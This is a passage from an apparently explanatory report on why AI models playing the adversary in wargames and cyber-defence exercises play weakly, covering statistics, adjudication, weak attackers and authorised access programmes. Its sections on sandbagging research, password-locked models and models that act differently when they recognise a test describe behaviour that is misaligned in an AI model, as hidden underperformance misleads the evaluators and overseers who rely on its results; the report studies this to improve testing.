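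The empty cell, the defender's score under hostile labels, could change this reading. If the defender also fell by 16 points, the wording would be hurting play in general, perhaps by making the brief longer or more confusing. If the defender fell by only 4 points, to 66, 12 of the attacker's 16 lost points would be specific to attacking under hostile labels.

The 2-point difference between the model's scores as attacker and defender also needs a baseline. If a player that moves at random scores 10 points more as the attacker than as the defender, attacking is the easier role, and the model's near-equal scores hide a weakness in attacking.

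The 16-point label effect could come from refusals, a provider's filter, milder plans or clichés that the hostile words prompt. The organiser would have to read the weaker games to find out which.

### How many games the comparison needs

Chance can easily produce differences of this size in a handful of games. If each game ends in a win or a loss, and p₁ and p₂ are the true win rates in two conditions, the number of games needed in each condition is approximately:

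**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For win rates of 45 and 55 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.495 ÷ 0.01, or about 390 games per condition.

If the scores in the worked example were win rates, detecting the label effect would take about 143 games per condition, and detecting the seat effect would take about 8,400. Checking whether hostile labels lower the attacker's win rate by 10 points more than the defender's would take about 780 games in each of the four cells, because the comparison combines four uncertain averages.

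Published tests are usually much smaller. Each model in *SocialGym* played most of the games 54 times. With 54 games per condition, an organiser could reliably detect only a difference of about 26 points or more. Payne's whole tournament had 21 games.

Counting turns instead of games makes a sample look larger than it is, since each move depends on the ones before it. For this reason, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), in which two agents repeatedly choose to attack or do nothing, counts each game as one observation. An organiser can often run fewer games by using the same starting positions and dice rolls in every condition.

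### League and Dawson's proposed experiments

League and Dawson propose three studies to find out where escalation in wargames comes from, and the same designs would help explain weak play. The study they would run first keeps the scenario and model version fixed. It varies whether players choose moves from a menu or describe them freely, and whether they set their own goals or receive them from the game.

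The next study would start with a historical crisis and alter it in stages to find the point where a model stops reproducing what happened. The last study would repeat both studies on other models.

Fixing the version matters because providers update and retire hosted models. When Cobben and colleagues wanted to repeat part of their experiment, they could not include Grok 4.1 Fast or Gemini 3 Pro because the providers had withdrawn them. League and Dawson prefer models that researchers can store themselves, although this may exclude the most advanced ones.

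They estimate that their first study needs a few hundred runs. With 400 runs, each comparison would be between two groups of 200 and could detect a difference of about 14 percentage points. That is enough if goals turn peaceful games into nuclear ones, as seemed to happen in their trial runs, but not enough to detect subtler effects.

A result from one model would also leave part of the dispute open. It could show that goals matter, but it couldn't measure what training contributes, because training would be the same in every run. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong figure. Only their third study, which compares models, could begin to show how large that bias is.

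### When the adjudicator is the problem

The adjudicator can also bias the outcome. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) used methods from two centuries of wargaming to study how AI judges decide outcomes. He took 378 actions from nine games of a scripted exercise. Each action came with the player's claim about its chance of success, and the adjudicator turned that claim into the number a 20-sided die had to reach. Epstein replayed the same actions with the same dice rolls, so he could trace every changed outcome to the adjudicator.

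In some versions, rulings came straight from a rulebook. In others, a model adjusted the rulebook's number, a model set the number freely, or four models ruled separately and the median became the final ruling. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the judges in the versions that used a single model.

The judge was much less consistent when it had more freedom. When Opus ruled on the same actions again, it changed 2.9 per cent of outcomes if it started from the rulebook's number and 15.9 per cent if it set the number itself. For Gemini, the figures were 6.1 and 13.5 per cent. Replacing one model with the other changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than this inconsistency alone would, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

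A stable overall success rate can hide these changes. The panel of four reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes rose by only 8. A judge biased against Red could also make Red's attacks fail and Blue's countermeasures succeed without changing the total. Epstein did not test for that bias. An organiser could do so by counting each side's successes separately and by showing the judge identical plans with the sides' names swapped.

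Using more judges does not automatically show which rulings are doubtful. The spread of the panel's estimates was almost unrelated to whether an outcome differed from the rulebook's (a correlation of 0.02). Panel members could also say they were unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

Epstein recommends publishing an adjudication statement with every evaluation. The statement would describe, among other things, the judge's method and settings, how often the judge disagrees with itself, and how many rulings each conclusion depends on. One finding from his exercise rested on only 15 rulings, and its frequency changed in every repeat run. Another rested on 190 rulings, and its frequency changed in only one repeat, by a single game.

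The paper is not peer-reviewed, and Epstein tested an exercise from his own project. It also measures consistency, not accuracy, because nobody knows the correct ruling on an invented crisis. Human experts offer an outside check if they score plans without knowing the player or the condition. They may still recognise a model's prose, and they may share a mistaken idea of the enemy.

Judging is easier when the game shows who is ahead. An AI judge that read transcripts from the study by He and colleagues agreed with the actual result in 92.5 per cent of comparisons between players. Agreement could be much lower for a war plan that nobody carries out.

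### Looking for ability that the model hides

Organisers can also compare Red with a copy of the same model that has been trained for the role. A large gain from a little training suggests that the model already had the ability. The UK AI Security Institute, with the research organisation FAR.AI, tested this and other ways to detect sandbagging.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between builders, who prepared five models, and auditors, who had to identify the sandbaggers. The builders trained two of the models, Cedar and Oak, to do worse on some tasks unless the input contained a hidden password, and gave some of the models odd habits as distractions. The auditors spent 160 working hours without permission to train the models and then 80 hours with it.

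| Model | What the builders had made | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a weaker model on many tasks | Wrong | Right |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | Right | Wrong |
| Maple | Honest model that sometimes switched languages | Wrong | Right |
| Baobab | Honest model that overused double negatives | Wrong | Wrong |
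| Yew | Honest small model padded to look larger | Wrong | Wrong |

In the first phase, the auditors classified one model in five correctly. They wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging and were confident that only Cedar should be released. In the second phase, they classified two in five correctly. They had done better in a practice round with simpler models, where they caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest models.

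Reading the transcripts did not work because Cedar made the same kinds of mistakes as a truly weak model. Yew was wrongly suspected because it looked like a large model but performed like a small one. Organisers make the same mistake when they assume that any famous model can play Red well. Giving the models new instructions was no more reliable, because some honest models improved more than Cedar did, even in response to irrelevant text.

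The auditors also used probes, simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, but they also responded to the double negatives, and the auditors did not trust the probes' results. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also notes that probes work differently from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

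Training on a single correct demonstration worked best. It restored the hidden performance of both sandbaggers. The auditors ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks, so that result came from later analysis. It was less reliable as proof of sandbagging. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 percentage points on hard science questions, and Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking tasks, though its password unlocked only 13. A Red that improves after training may therefore have learned something new.

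Training the sandbagging models not to refuse did not improve their scores. So if an organiser removes a model's refusals and its play doesn't improve, the organiser can't conclude that the model was already doing its best.

These results do not give a general detection rate, since they come from five models and one team of auditors. The builders also installed the underperformance directly, and it may be easier to undo than reluctance that develops in ordinary training. Taylor and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers, and they expect sandbagging to be harder to detect in open-ended work such as a battle plan.

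Multiple-choice moves allow a simpler check, borrowed from tests for faked memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who doesn't know the answers should do about as well as guessing. Someone who does significantly worse must know the right answers to avoid them.

Models may not fake weakness by avoiding the right answers. When the researchers told small models to underperform, the models favoured certain positions on the list instead. In the follow-up *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E or F more than half the time. When Red chooses from a menu, an organiser can check whether it avoids winning moves or favours certain positions, provided that the order of the moves changes between games. If Red never picks the winning move, it may also just avoid moves of that kind, without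 having identified this one as winning.

### If the model recognises a test

All of these comparisons assume that the model treats both versions of an exercise alike. If it recognises both as tests and reacts the same way to each, the effect largely cancels out. The comparison becomes unreliable when one version looks more like a test than the other.

The model in the worked example might think the hostile brief is a safety test and hold back to appear harmless. In that case, the 16-point label effect would measure its reaction to being tested, and the model might score 68 in an exercise it believed was real. It could also mistake the neutral brief for a school puzzle and try unusually hard.

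The same problem affects the other comparisons. Playing the attacker looks more like a test of dangerous abilities than playing the defender does. An order to win at any cost may look like a trap, and a model may have learned the solution to a famous small game from its training texts. A model that expects a judge may write plans to please the judge, and one that suspects an audit may behave differently during training.

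*Propensities Please* (2026) uses this sensitivity deliberately. The model answers data-analysis questions either on their own or after a note saying that high scorers will lose some of their abilities. Its instructions tell it to underperform secretly in that situation. If its score falls only when the note is present, the questions can't be too hard for it. The design can show that a model is able to sandbag on request, but not how often it would do so unprompted.

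Cobben and colleagues had one model check the written reasoning of ten others for signs that they had noticed the test and changed their behaviour. It found such signs in 0.34 per cent of cases on average, and in no more than 2 per cent for any model. The check can miss cases where a model notices the test but doesn't write that down. An organiser who uses it should report the rate separately for each condition, because a low average could hide a high rate under the hostile labels.

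## What a weak adversary does to the testing of defences

Whether Red is unwilling or unable to attack well, the exercise leaves out attacks that a better adversary would have tried, and the defence may look safer than it is.

### A lower bound on risk

Let p(a) be the chance that attack a succeeds against a particular defence within the scope of the exercise. Red tries only some of the possible attacks, so its best result is a lower bound, as with the effort gap:

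**highest p(a) among the attacks tried ≤ highest p(a) among all possible attacks**

An exercise can estimate only the left side. The right side is the risk from the best possible attacker.

When the adversary is weak, an exercise's bad news about a defence is more reliable than its good news. If Red's best attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the best possible attack succeeds at least that often. But if Red's best succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, the best possible attack could succeed anywhere from 5 to 100 per cent of the time.

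Running the same weak Red more often does not help, because the error has two parts:

**measured rate − best possible rate = (measured rate − Red's true rate) + (Red's true rate − best possible rate)**

More runs reduce the error from chance but not the bias. Suppose Red's true success rate is 5 per cent and the best possible rate is 60 per cent. With 100 runs, the measured rate will usually be within about 4 points of Red's true rate, and with 10,000 runs, within about 0.4 points. Both results will be about 55 points below the best possible rate, but the larger test will look more trustworthy.

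### Choosing between two defences

A weak Red can also make the worse of two defences look better. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Soft attacks stopped | Strong attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 95 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Defence B | 85 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

Defence A might block commands that appear in well-known attack scripts, while defence B limits what any one account can reach. A company that tests only with weak attacks will buy A, even though A lets through 60 in 100 strong attacks and B lets through 30.

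A statistical test would not reveal the company's mistake. If the two defences were equally good against soft attacks, a 10-point difference in samples of this size would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. A larger sample of soft attacks would make the company even more confident in the wrong choice.

A is still the better purchase if fewer than a quarter of real attacks are strong. If a fraction s are strong, A stops 95 − 55s attacks in every hundred and B stops 85 − 15s. The two are equal when s is 0.25, and B is better above that. This calculation assumes that attackers do not react to the defence, but an attacker who learns that the company uses A has a good reason to switch to a strong attack.

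### One defender against many attackers

Research on autonomous network defence, in which software protects a network without human help, has measured how the choice of attacker affects test results. Researchers can keep the same defender and change only the attacker. Many use the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions on a simulated company network. Defenders mostly lose points for the damage an attacker does, so scores are negative and 0 is perfect.

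*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the extreme case of a weak adversary, an attacker that did nothing. The winner of one challenge scored a perfect 0 in every game against this attacker, as a defender that took no action presumably would have.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, tested a published defender called KEEP against scripted attackers of different strength. They built the strongest, Wrecker, by hand from the CAGE 4 challenge's standard attacker. Wrecker breaks into machines faster, disrupts them more often, and keeps returning to machines it already fully controls. They also built milder versions with a weaker preference for returning to those machines.

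| Attacker | KEEP's average score |
|---|---|
| Mildest of eight other scripted attackers | −99 |
| Standard attacker | −187 |
| Wrecker's speed and disruption, next machine chosen at random | −317 |
| The same, with 16% of the choice weighted to machines it controls | −539 |
| The same, with 32% | −773 |
| Wrecker (64%) | −1,116 |

An average over 100 games against the standard attacker has a standard error of about 6 points. Ten thousand games would reduce that to less than 1 point, but would not show that a modified script could make KEEP lose another 928 points. Wrecker is probably not the worst case either, because Rice and colleagues specified it without an automated search for a stronger attacker.

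Against the weaker attacker, the score also depended more on how often a defender restored machines to a clean state. The simulator deducts one point each time a defender orders a restoration, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. These penalties made up 41 per cent of KEEP's losses against the standard attacker but only 7 per cent against Wrecker. They also accounted for 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and a rival defender, H-MARL Expert, in the standard test. Most of that gap therefore reflected how often the two defenders restored machines rather than how well they resisted intruders.

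A weak attacker can also hide the value of a good defence. Rice and colleagues gave KEEP a simple supervisor that restored compromised machines. It improved the score by about 12 points against the standard attacker, which is barely distinguishable from chance, and by about 625 points against Wrecker. The supervisor could see the simulator's true state, which no real defender can, so these figures show the room for improvement rather than what a company could achieve.

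In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) used language models to plan attacks on four trained defenders. They kept each defender the same while varying the attacker.

| Attack planner | HMARL3 | MARL | GNN | HMARL4 | Average extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard script | −133 | −171 | −202 | −941 | – |
| GPT-4o | −192 | −324 | −351 | −845 | 49% |
| Small model without special training | −598 | −436 | −499 | −1,701 | 183% |
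| Same small model, trained to attack | −850 | −1,717 | −2,084 | −2,242 | 628% |

If Masukawa and colleagues had tested no attacker stronger than GPT-4o, the defenders would have seemed fairly robust. GPT-4o did poorly partly because the team had developed the prompts around the small model. The 628 per cent figure is also a lower bound, even though the team trained a separate attacker for each defender.

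The ranking of the defenders did not change steadily with attacker strength. HMARL3 came first against the standard script, third against the untrained small model, and first again against the trained one, which was the strongest attacker tried. A weak test can therefore lead to the right choice of defence, but its results alone aren't enough to tell whether it has.

### Fixes tested against a replayed attack

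Testers can also overrate a defence when the attack is realistic but never changes. In *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026), language model agents proposed fixes for a company network that had been attacked. The agents applied each fix to an emulated network running real firewall, switch and router software, and the system then replayed the same scripted attack. A fix succeeded if fewer steps of the attack worked and the network passed two connection checks. Of 583 fixes, 46.7 per cent succeeded.

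The fixed script is useful because any change in the outcome must come from the fix. But the study did not vary the attacker's strength, so its success rate applies only to attackers that follow a script. Some fixes removed permission to run a tool the attack relied on, such as the download program curl, and a live attacker could switch to another tool. Even in the replays, some fixes failed because they disabled one program when the attack had an equivalent available.

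The agents also read a report of the same attack later used to judge their fixes, so they could in principle have tailored a fix to the test. Frydman and colleagues acknowledge this and make no claims about attackers that adapt.

### Defenders trained against narrow attacks

When a defender learns from its attackers, a narrow Red attacker affects what the defender learns as well as how it scores. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) trained six defenders for the second CAGE challenge, mainly against two scripted attackers. One of the attackers, Meander, explores the network and avoids machines it has already broken into. They then created RandomMeander, which can attack the same machine again. It wastes turns on machines it still holds, but it also retakes machines it has lost.

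RandomMeander did less damage than Meander against three simple, untrained defenders, including one that took no action. Yet five of the six trained defenders lost between 11 and 65 per cent more points against RandomMeander than against Meander. Its unfamiliar behaviour evidently mattered more than its inefficiency, so an attacker can be weaker in general and still be harder for a particular defender to handle.

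Two of the six defenders, Tuned PPO and TL + Embedding, also swapped ranks, much as in the invented example. Against Meander, Tuned PPO lost 22.8 points and TL + Embedding lost 24.3. Against RandomMeander, Tuned PPO lost 37.5 and TL + Embedding lost 27.0. The gap against Meander is small enough that it could be chance. All six defenders still did far better than the untrained ones, and the typical drop was only about 7 points. Wolk and colleagues note that even this small drop may mean that a more effective, untested attacker exists.

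Better-designed defenders may generalise further. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that a defender that represents the network as a graph of connected machines coped with two new attackers without retraining. However, the new attackers were "Sleepy" variants of the two standard ones, and the defender did well partly by exploiting their weaknesses. The GNN defender in the *Trident* table is based on this work, and its losses grew roughly tenfold against an attacker trained to beat it.

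Training against a harder attacker is not guaranteed to solve the problem. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against the 32 per cent version of Wrecker in three runs. One run improved the average score against that attacker by about 70 points, while the other two made it worse by about 52 and 124. Three runs against the full Wrecker all improved the average score, by 25 to 109 points, but these gains are small compared with a loss of more than 1,100.

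### Plans that Red never challenged

A plan can succeed in a wargame because Red missed the obvious counter to it. Suppose Blue's plan depends on bringing all its reinforcements through one port. If Red fights only at the border, Blue wins and the record contains nothing about the port. Checking the adjudicator's rulings would not uncover the problem, because they may all have been correct.

In the Arctic wargame, ChatGPT played Russia and never made a nuclear threat, so the game did not test whether NATO's players could keep their coalition together under one. In Millennium Challenge 2002, Red found a damaging reply to Blue's plan, but the controllers reversed its effects. Measuring how much a weak adversary harms a test would require replaying the same Blue plan against a stronger Red, which neither exercise did.

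Language models playing the adversary may be prone to this failure. *From Promise to Peril* (Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) argues that models playing Red often fail to adapt as a scenario develops. It is a position paper about models that are now more than a year old, so it gives reason to suspect the problem but doesn't show how often current models fail. The risk is probably greater when the same model also wrote Blue's plan, because it may overlook the same move on both sides.

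A high win rate against a weak opponent is poor evidence of strength. In *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a benchmark built on a new strategy game, one model won 80 per cent of 50 games against a player moving at random but lost all 50 against a program that followed set rules.

Before the game, the organiser can ask specialists how they would expect a competent enemy to respond, and afterwards check which of those responses Red tried. If Red never threatened the port, the organiser can report that the plan's dependence on it remains untested.

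### When a weak adversary is enough

A weak adversary is still useful for finding gross errors, because failing against a weak attack is enough to show that a defence doesn't work. In *COHORT*, filtering rules on network devices reduced the attack in only 5.8 per cent of 139 attempts. The rules often looked correct but were at the wrong point in the network or in the wrong order. Testing a fix cost an average of $0.47 and took about two minutes, so paying for a stronger attacker to find the same mistakes would be wasteful.

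The same scripted attack can also serve as a routine check after each change to a network. If an attack that failed last week succeeds today, a defence has stopped working. Red needs to be consistent for this purpose, because an inventive Red would make the cause harder to identify.

A weak adversary is also reasonable to use for training people. New staff can practise reading alerts, reporting an intrusion and isolating a machine against an opponent they have some chance of beating. The instructor should vary the attacks, because people may also learn habits that work against only one Red. The trainees' win rate measures their progress against that opponent and should not be read as an estimate of how they would do against a real intruder.

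The strongest argument for using a weak Red to measure risk is that many real attackers may be mediocre too. A small firm that mostly faces criminals reusing old tools could learn more from a Red that imitates those criminals than from an elite attacker. But a model that refuses to write an exploit or gives up after ten failures is a poor stand-in for a careless but persistent thief. The organiser also needs evidence about who is likely to attack, and that evidence can go out of date quickly now that anyone can download a model that builds working exploits.

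None of these uses justifies certifying a defence as safe, choosing between two close competitors, or estimating the damage a determined enemy could do. For those purposes, the organiser needs the strongest Red available and a plain statement of what that Red did not try.

### Decision laundering

Decision laundering means using a simulated result to lend authority to a choice already made. A ministry that has settled on a plan might commission a wargame, accept a timid Red, and announce that the plan succeeded in 95 per cent of 1,000 games. Even if the figure were accurate, it would add almost nothing to the case for the plan, because Red had little chance of defeating it.

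A game can be biased in the plan's favour without anyone intending it. The plan's supporters may write Red's instructions and consider a cautious Red realistic, or they may keep adjusting an aggressive Red until its behaviour seems reasonable to them. Language models make this easier because each game costs little to run. An organiser can try several versions of Red and report the results of the most convenient one, and a thousand runs look more rigorous than an afternoon's discussion among officers.

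Shrivastava and colleagues cite a 1979 argument by Brewer and Blair that computer simulations of crisis decisions may mislead policymakers because they can't capture the complexity of real decisions. Lamparth and colleagues expect states to try out language models in war planning, partly because the models make wargames cheaper and faster, but they advise decision-makers to be cautious about letting models replace human recommendations.

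The result seems more reliable than it is when people pass on the number without describing Red. The CAGE 4 leaderboard, for example, gives one average score per entry, and readers have to look in other documents to find out which attacker the entry faced. A decision-maker who sees only "95 per cent" cannot tell whether the plan was strong or the opponent was weak.

The clearest safeguard is to write down, before the first game, what result would change the decision. If the ministry would adopt the plan whatever happened, the exercise may still be good practice for its staff, but it does not test the plan. Someone with no stake in the plan should write Red's instructions, and the published result should include every version of Red that the organiser tried.

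## Drawing out stronger play through instructions, planning aids and access

An organiser can often strengthen a weak Red without training a new model. They can rewrite the brief, help with the planning or arrange access to a version that refuses less. Researchers have tested some of these changes, while others are advice from people who reviewed a disappointing game.

### Rewriting the Arctic brief

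The most detailed advice comes from the Arctic wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia and specialists found its play too sensible. Wolfe attributes many of the faults to the institute's own instructions and proposes changes to them.

One instruction required the model to write a strategic rationale of two or three sentences each turn and to sum up each Russian institution's view in one line. The rationales mostly described what a move would achieve, without explaining why the model preferred it to other moves. Wolfe would replace this instruction with a decision audit. The model would consider alternatives before committing to a move, then record why it rejected them and how its choice advanced its objective. The audit should go only to the gamemaster and the evaluators, since a real government would not share its reasoning with NATO.

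The other main revisions follow the same pattern.

| Original instruction, in paraphrase | Effect in the game | Proposed revision |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh Russia's priorities each turn (no final objective given) | Moves were alike in style but did not build towards a clear outcome | Set one objective at the start, written by the gamemaster or the model, and keep it visible to the gamemaster |
| Give Putin's regime the greatest weight | Russia behaved like a rational bureaucracy | Describe the leader's risk tolerance, personal triggers and way of signalling, and filter every decision through that profile |
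| Add 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight if NATO uses force | Pressure rose in small steps that seemed unrelated to NATO's moves | Make large shifts on set conditions, such as more risk after a humiliation and a sharp retreat after a decisive show of force |
| Rely on general knowledge of Russia's practical limits | Every operation ran smoothly | Name the officials and specify shortages, delays and points where information gets distorted |

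These are proposals for a future game, and Wolfe warns that it will still be hard to check how accurate a simulated adversary is. A clear objective should make Red stronger, while shortages and distorted information should make it weaker but more like Russia. An organiser looking for the worst that Russia could do to a plan might therefore add the objective and leave out the shortages.

Wolfe blames the escalation penalty for some of the model's caution but does not propose removing it. Instead, the triggers and the leader's profile would override the caution when conditions called for it. A simple version of the model's choice shows how that could work:

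**value of a move = progress towards the objective − λ × risk**

Here λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty. In an invented example, a mild move scores 3 for progress and 1 for risk, and a bold move scores 6 and 5. If λ is 1, the mild move wins by 2 to 1. If a humiliation cuts λ to 0.5, the bold move wins by 3.5 to 2.5. Removing the penalty would set λ to zero, and Red would ignore retaliation, which no real government does. So the organiser should probably adjust the penalty to fit the leader instead of removing it.

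### Changes with experimental support

League and Dawson's border dispute and GPT-5.2's reversal in Payne's tournament both support stating an explicit goal, although neither isolates the goal's effect.

Telling the model which tactics lose can also help. In Diplomacy, after researchers told Mistral Small that keeping units in place never won, it ordered them to stay put less than half as often. The model became more active, but it didn't necessarily choose better moves.

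Asking the model to make a strong effort takes almost no work. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing and translation tasks, work produced after such a request won about three-quarters of the decided comparisons. An organiser shouldn't expect the same gain in a war plan, where better prose doesn't help, but can test the request in a few minutes.

Expert-written plans gave the clearest improvement in an actual attack. In the Canadian study of lateral movement, three models completed every task on the first route when a human expert gave them the steps. The expert accounts for part of that success, but this doesn't matter to a company that only wants to test its defences. The company may still want some runs without the plan, because an agent that follows a list is less likely to find a route the expert overlooked.

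Experiments with describing the leader have had mixed results. Hogan and Brennen's hawkish persona changed the play, and it stated what the leader wanted and what he would risk to get it. The bare labels that Lamparth and colleagues used had no significant effect. A profile of Putin should therefore contain fewer adjectives and more statements such as "will accept the loss of a ship to avoid withdrawing in public", if specialists agree that they are true. Neither experiment tested whether a profile makes the play more like a real leader's.

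### Changes that still need a test

#### Taking out cautious wording

Elbaum and Panter made a small model milder by adding a few words about de-escalation, but they did not test the reverse. An organiser can still check the brief for phrases such as "avoid unnecessary escalation" and ask whether the enemy's real orders would contain them.

#### Recording rejected alternatives

A strong move that the audit lists as rejected for being too harmful is one Red thought of, whereas Red may never have found a strong move that is missing from the audit. But writing the audit could also weaken Red's play. Elbaum and Panter's nations became milder when they had to write private thoughts about unwanted reactions, and Wolfe's audit is a fairly similar request. To check for this, an organiser could ask for the audit before the move in half of the games and after it in the other half. An audit written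 afterwards cannot change that turn's choice, and the scaffold can keep it out of the history so that it doesn't affect later turns.

#### Forecasting before deciding

A model that plans and predicts in one step can assume that Blue will do whatever the plan requires. To prevent this, the scaffold can prompt the model to forecast Blue's reply to each possible move before prompting it for a decision. Payne used a version of this separation in every game of his tournament, so his results can't be used to tell whether it helped. GPT-5.2 accurately described its own passivity in one game that it lost, which suggests that reflection alone may not be enough.

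The forecasts are useful even if they don't improve the play, because the organiser can compare them with what Blue did. The comparison can help show whether a weak Red is predicting Blue badly or predicting Blue well and still making feeble moves.

#### Using several models

Models differ in which moves they are willing to make, so several models might cover more of the enemy's options than one. If each of k models independently has a chance p of proposing the decisive move, the chance that at least one proposes it is:

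**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If three models each have an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a good move, the chance that at least one finds it is about 66 per cent. The gain is smaller if the models have learned from the same texts and overlook the same moves. Someone also has to recognise the good proposal. If the models must agree on one plan, they may discard the boldest idea, and Wolfe suspects that language models lean towards consensus. It would be safer to have each model write its plan separately and let a specialist choose one.

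#### A human challenger

The Arctic gamemaster checked for obvious errors but did not question moves for being timid. A challenger could ask one fixed question before each move becomes final: "What is the most damaging move the rules allow, and why did you not choose it?" Red would then keep its move or replace it, and the organiser would save both versions.

The challenger shouldn't suggest moves, because the exercise would then measure the challenger's skill. An agreeable model may also escalate just because a person seems dissatisfied. Asking the same question about some of the bold moves would help reveal this. If Red abandons good bold moves as readily as timid ones, it is reacting to the question rather than to the weakness of its plan.

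### When aggression becomes caricature

A simulated leader should take drastic risks when the real one would. Wolfe wants a more volatile Russia but warns against unpredictability for its own sake. A simulated Russia that threatens nuclear war every turn is no more realistic than one that never does. Models can easily exaggerate a villain. Yi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 turned a manipulative queen into a shouting one.

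The organiser can measure whether those circumstances matter:

**trigger effect = share of turns with a drastic move after the trigger − share of other turns with one**

Suppose Red makes a drastic move in 60 per cent of turns after a public humiliation and in 10 per cent of other turns. The trigger effect is the difference, 50 percentage points. Another Red, told only to be ruthless, might make drastic moves in 90 per cent of turns after a humiliation and 85 per cent of other turns. It looks more dangerous, but its trigger effect is only 5 points, so NATO's players could learn almost nothing from it about what provokes or deters Russia.

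A large trigger effect shows that the model is following the profile, but the profile may still be wrong. If the profile's writer thinks Putin is paranoid and vengeful, the model will act out that opinion, and the players may mistake the model's moves for independent confirmation. Specialists who did not write the profile should therefore judge the moves.

In a security exercise, pressure to win at any cost carries a different risk, which is that an agent may attack outside the scope, where the target could be a real person. Organisers should make sure the network controls work before they push for more aggression.

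### Access to models that refuse less

Better instructions can't help when a provider's filter blocks the reply. The user needs a different level of access. If the new access changes only the filter, it is elicitation in the strict sense, because it reveals more of the same model's ability.

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had programmes for security professionals who could prove their identity and the work they did. OpenAI's is called Daybreak, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels.

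| Level | Who can apply | What it opens | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and some other models, for defensive work | Usually no change on GPT-6 Astra and newer models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
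| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and checking whether flaws are real | Does not include red teaming |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users by default | Penetration testing, adversary emulation and exploit development | Does not include attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users by default | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government |

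None of these levels removes every safeguard. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems the user owns or has explicit permission to test. Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks, extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data at every level. An exercise that imitates a ransomware gang may therefore need a human or a fixed script for the final steps.

#### Filters and the refusals beneath them

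The lower level of access can be enough for a defender but not for Red. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes an earlier stage of the programme, in which vetted users met fewer refusals from the filter. OpenAI still blocked credential theft, stealth and persistence, which many emulated attackers need. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration of a published flaw for an unvetted user but wrote it for a vetted one. When the vetted user asked it to run the attack on a live target, it offered defensive checks instead. GPT-5.5-Cyber, trained mainly to be more permissive, built the attack.

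OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured the same difference on advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removed the filter, but Sol completed only half a percentage point more of the requests because the model itself refused nearly all the rest. Saebo and colleagues found that filters and automatic switches caused almost every refusal by closed models in their tests. These results are compatible because a filter that acts first can hide the fact that the model would have refused anyway. An organiser who gets the filter removed may therefore find that the model still refuses.

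These are OpenAI's figures for its own products, on requests it chose for their difficulty. They measure whether the model does what it is asked, not how well it attacks. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. Sol scored higher on another test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to the Cyber model sometimes writing shorter reports. Sol also led on a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 turns. An organiser with Red access could try both models and use the Cyber model for any step that Sol refuses.

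GPT-5.6-Cyber also had extra training in security work, which may explain part of its advantage over Sol. Comparing Sol with and without the filter gives a clearer measure of how far Sol performed below its ability.

A later model shows the same pattern. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks in OpenAI's RemoteExploitBench test, while GPT-6 Astra with Blue access refused them all. In September, OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced security abilities to a group of testers and then to Blue users. According to its later help page, Blue users still get the standard safeguards on Astra unless their organisation also has Red approval.

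#### Getting and using the access

An in-house red team applying to Anthropic needs evidence of its company's security programme and its own experience. The team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and the company must attest to background checks and controls on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but warns that high demand is causing delays, so an organiser should apply well before the exercise.

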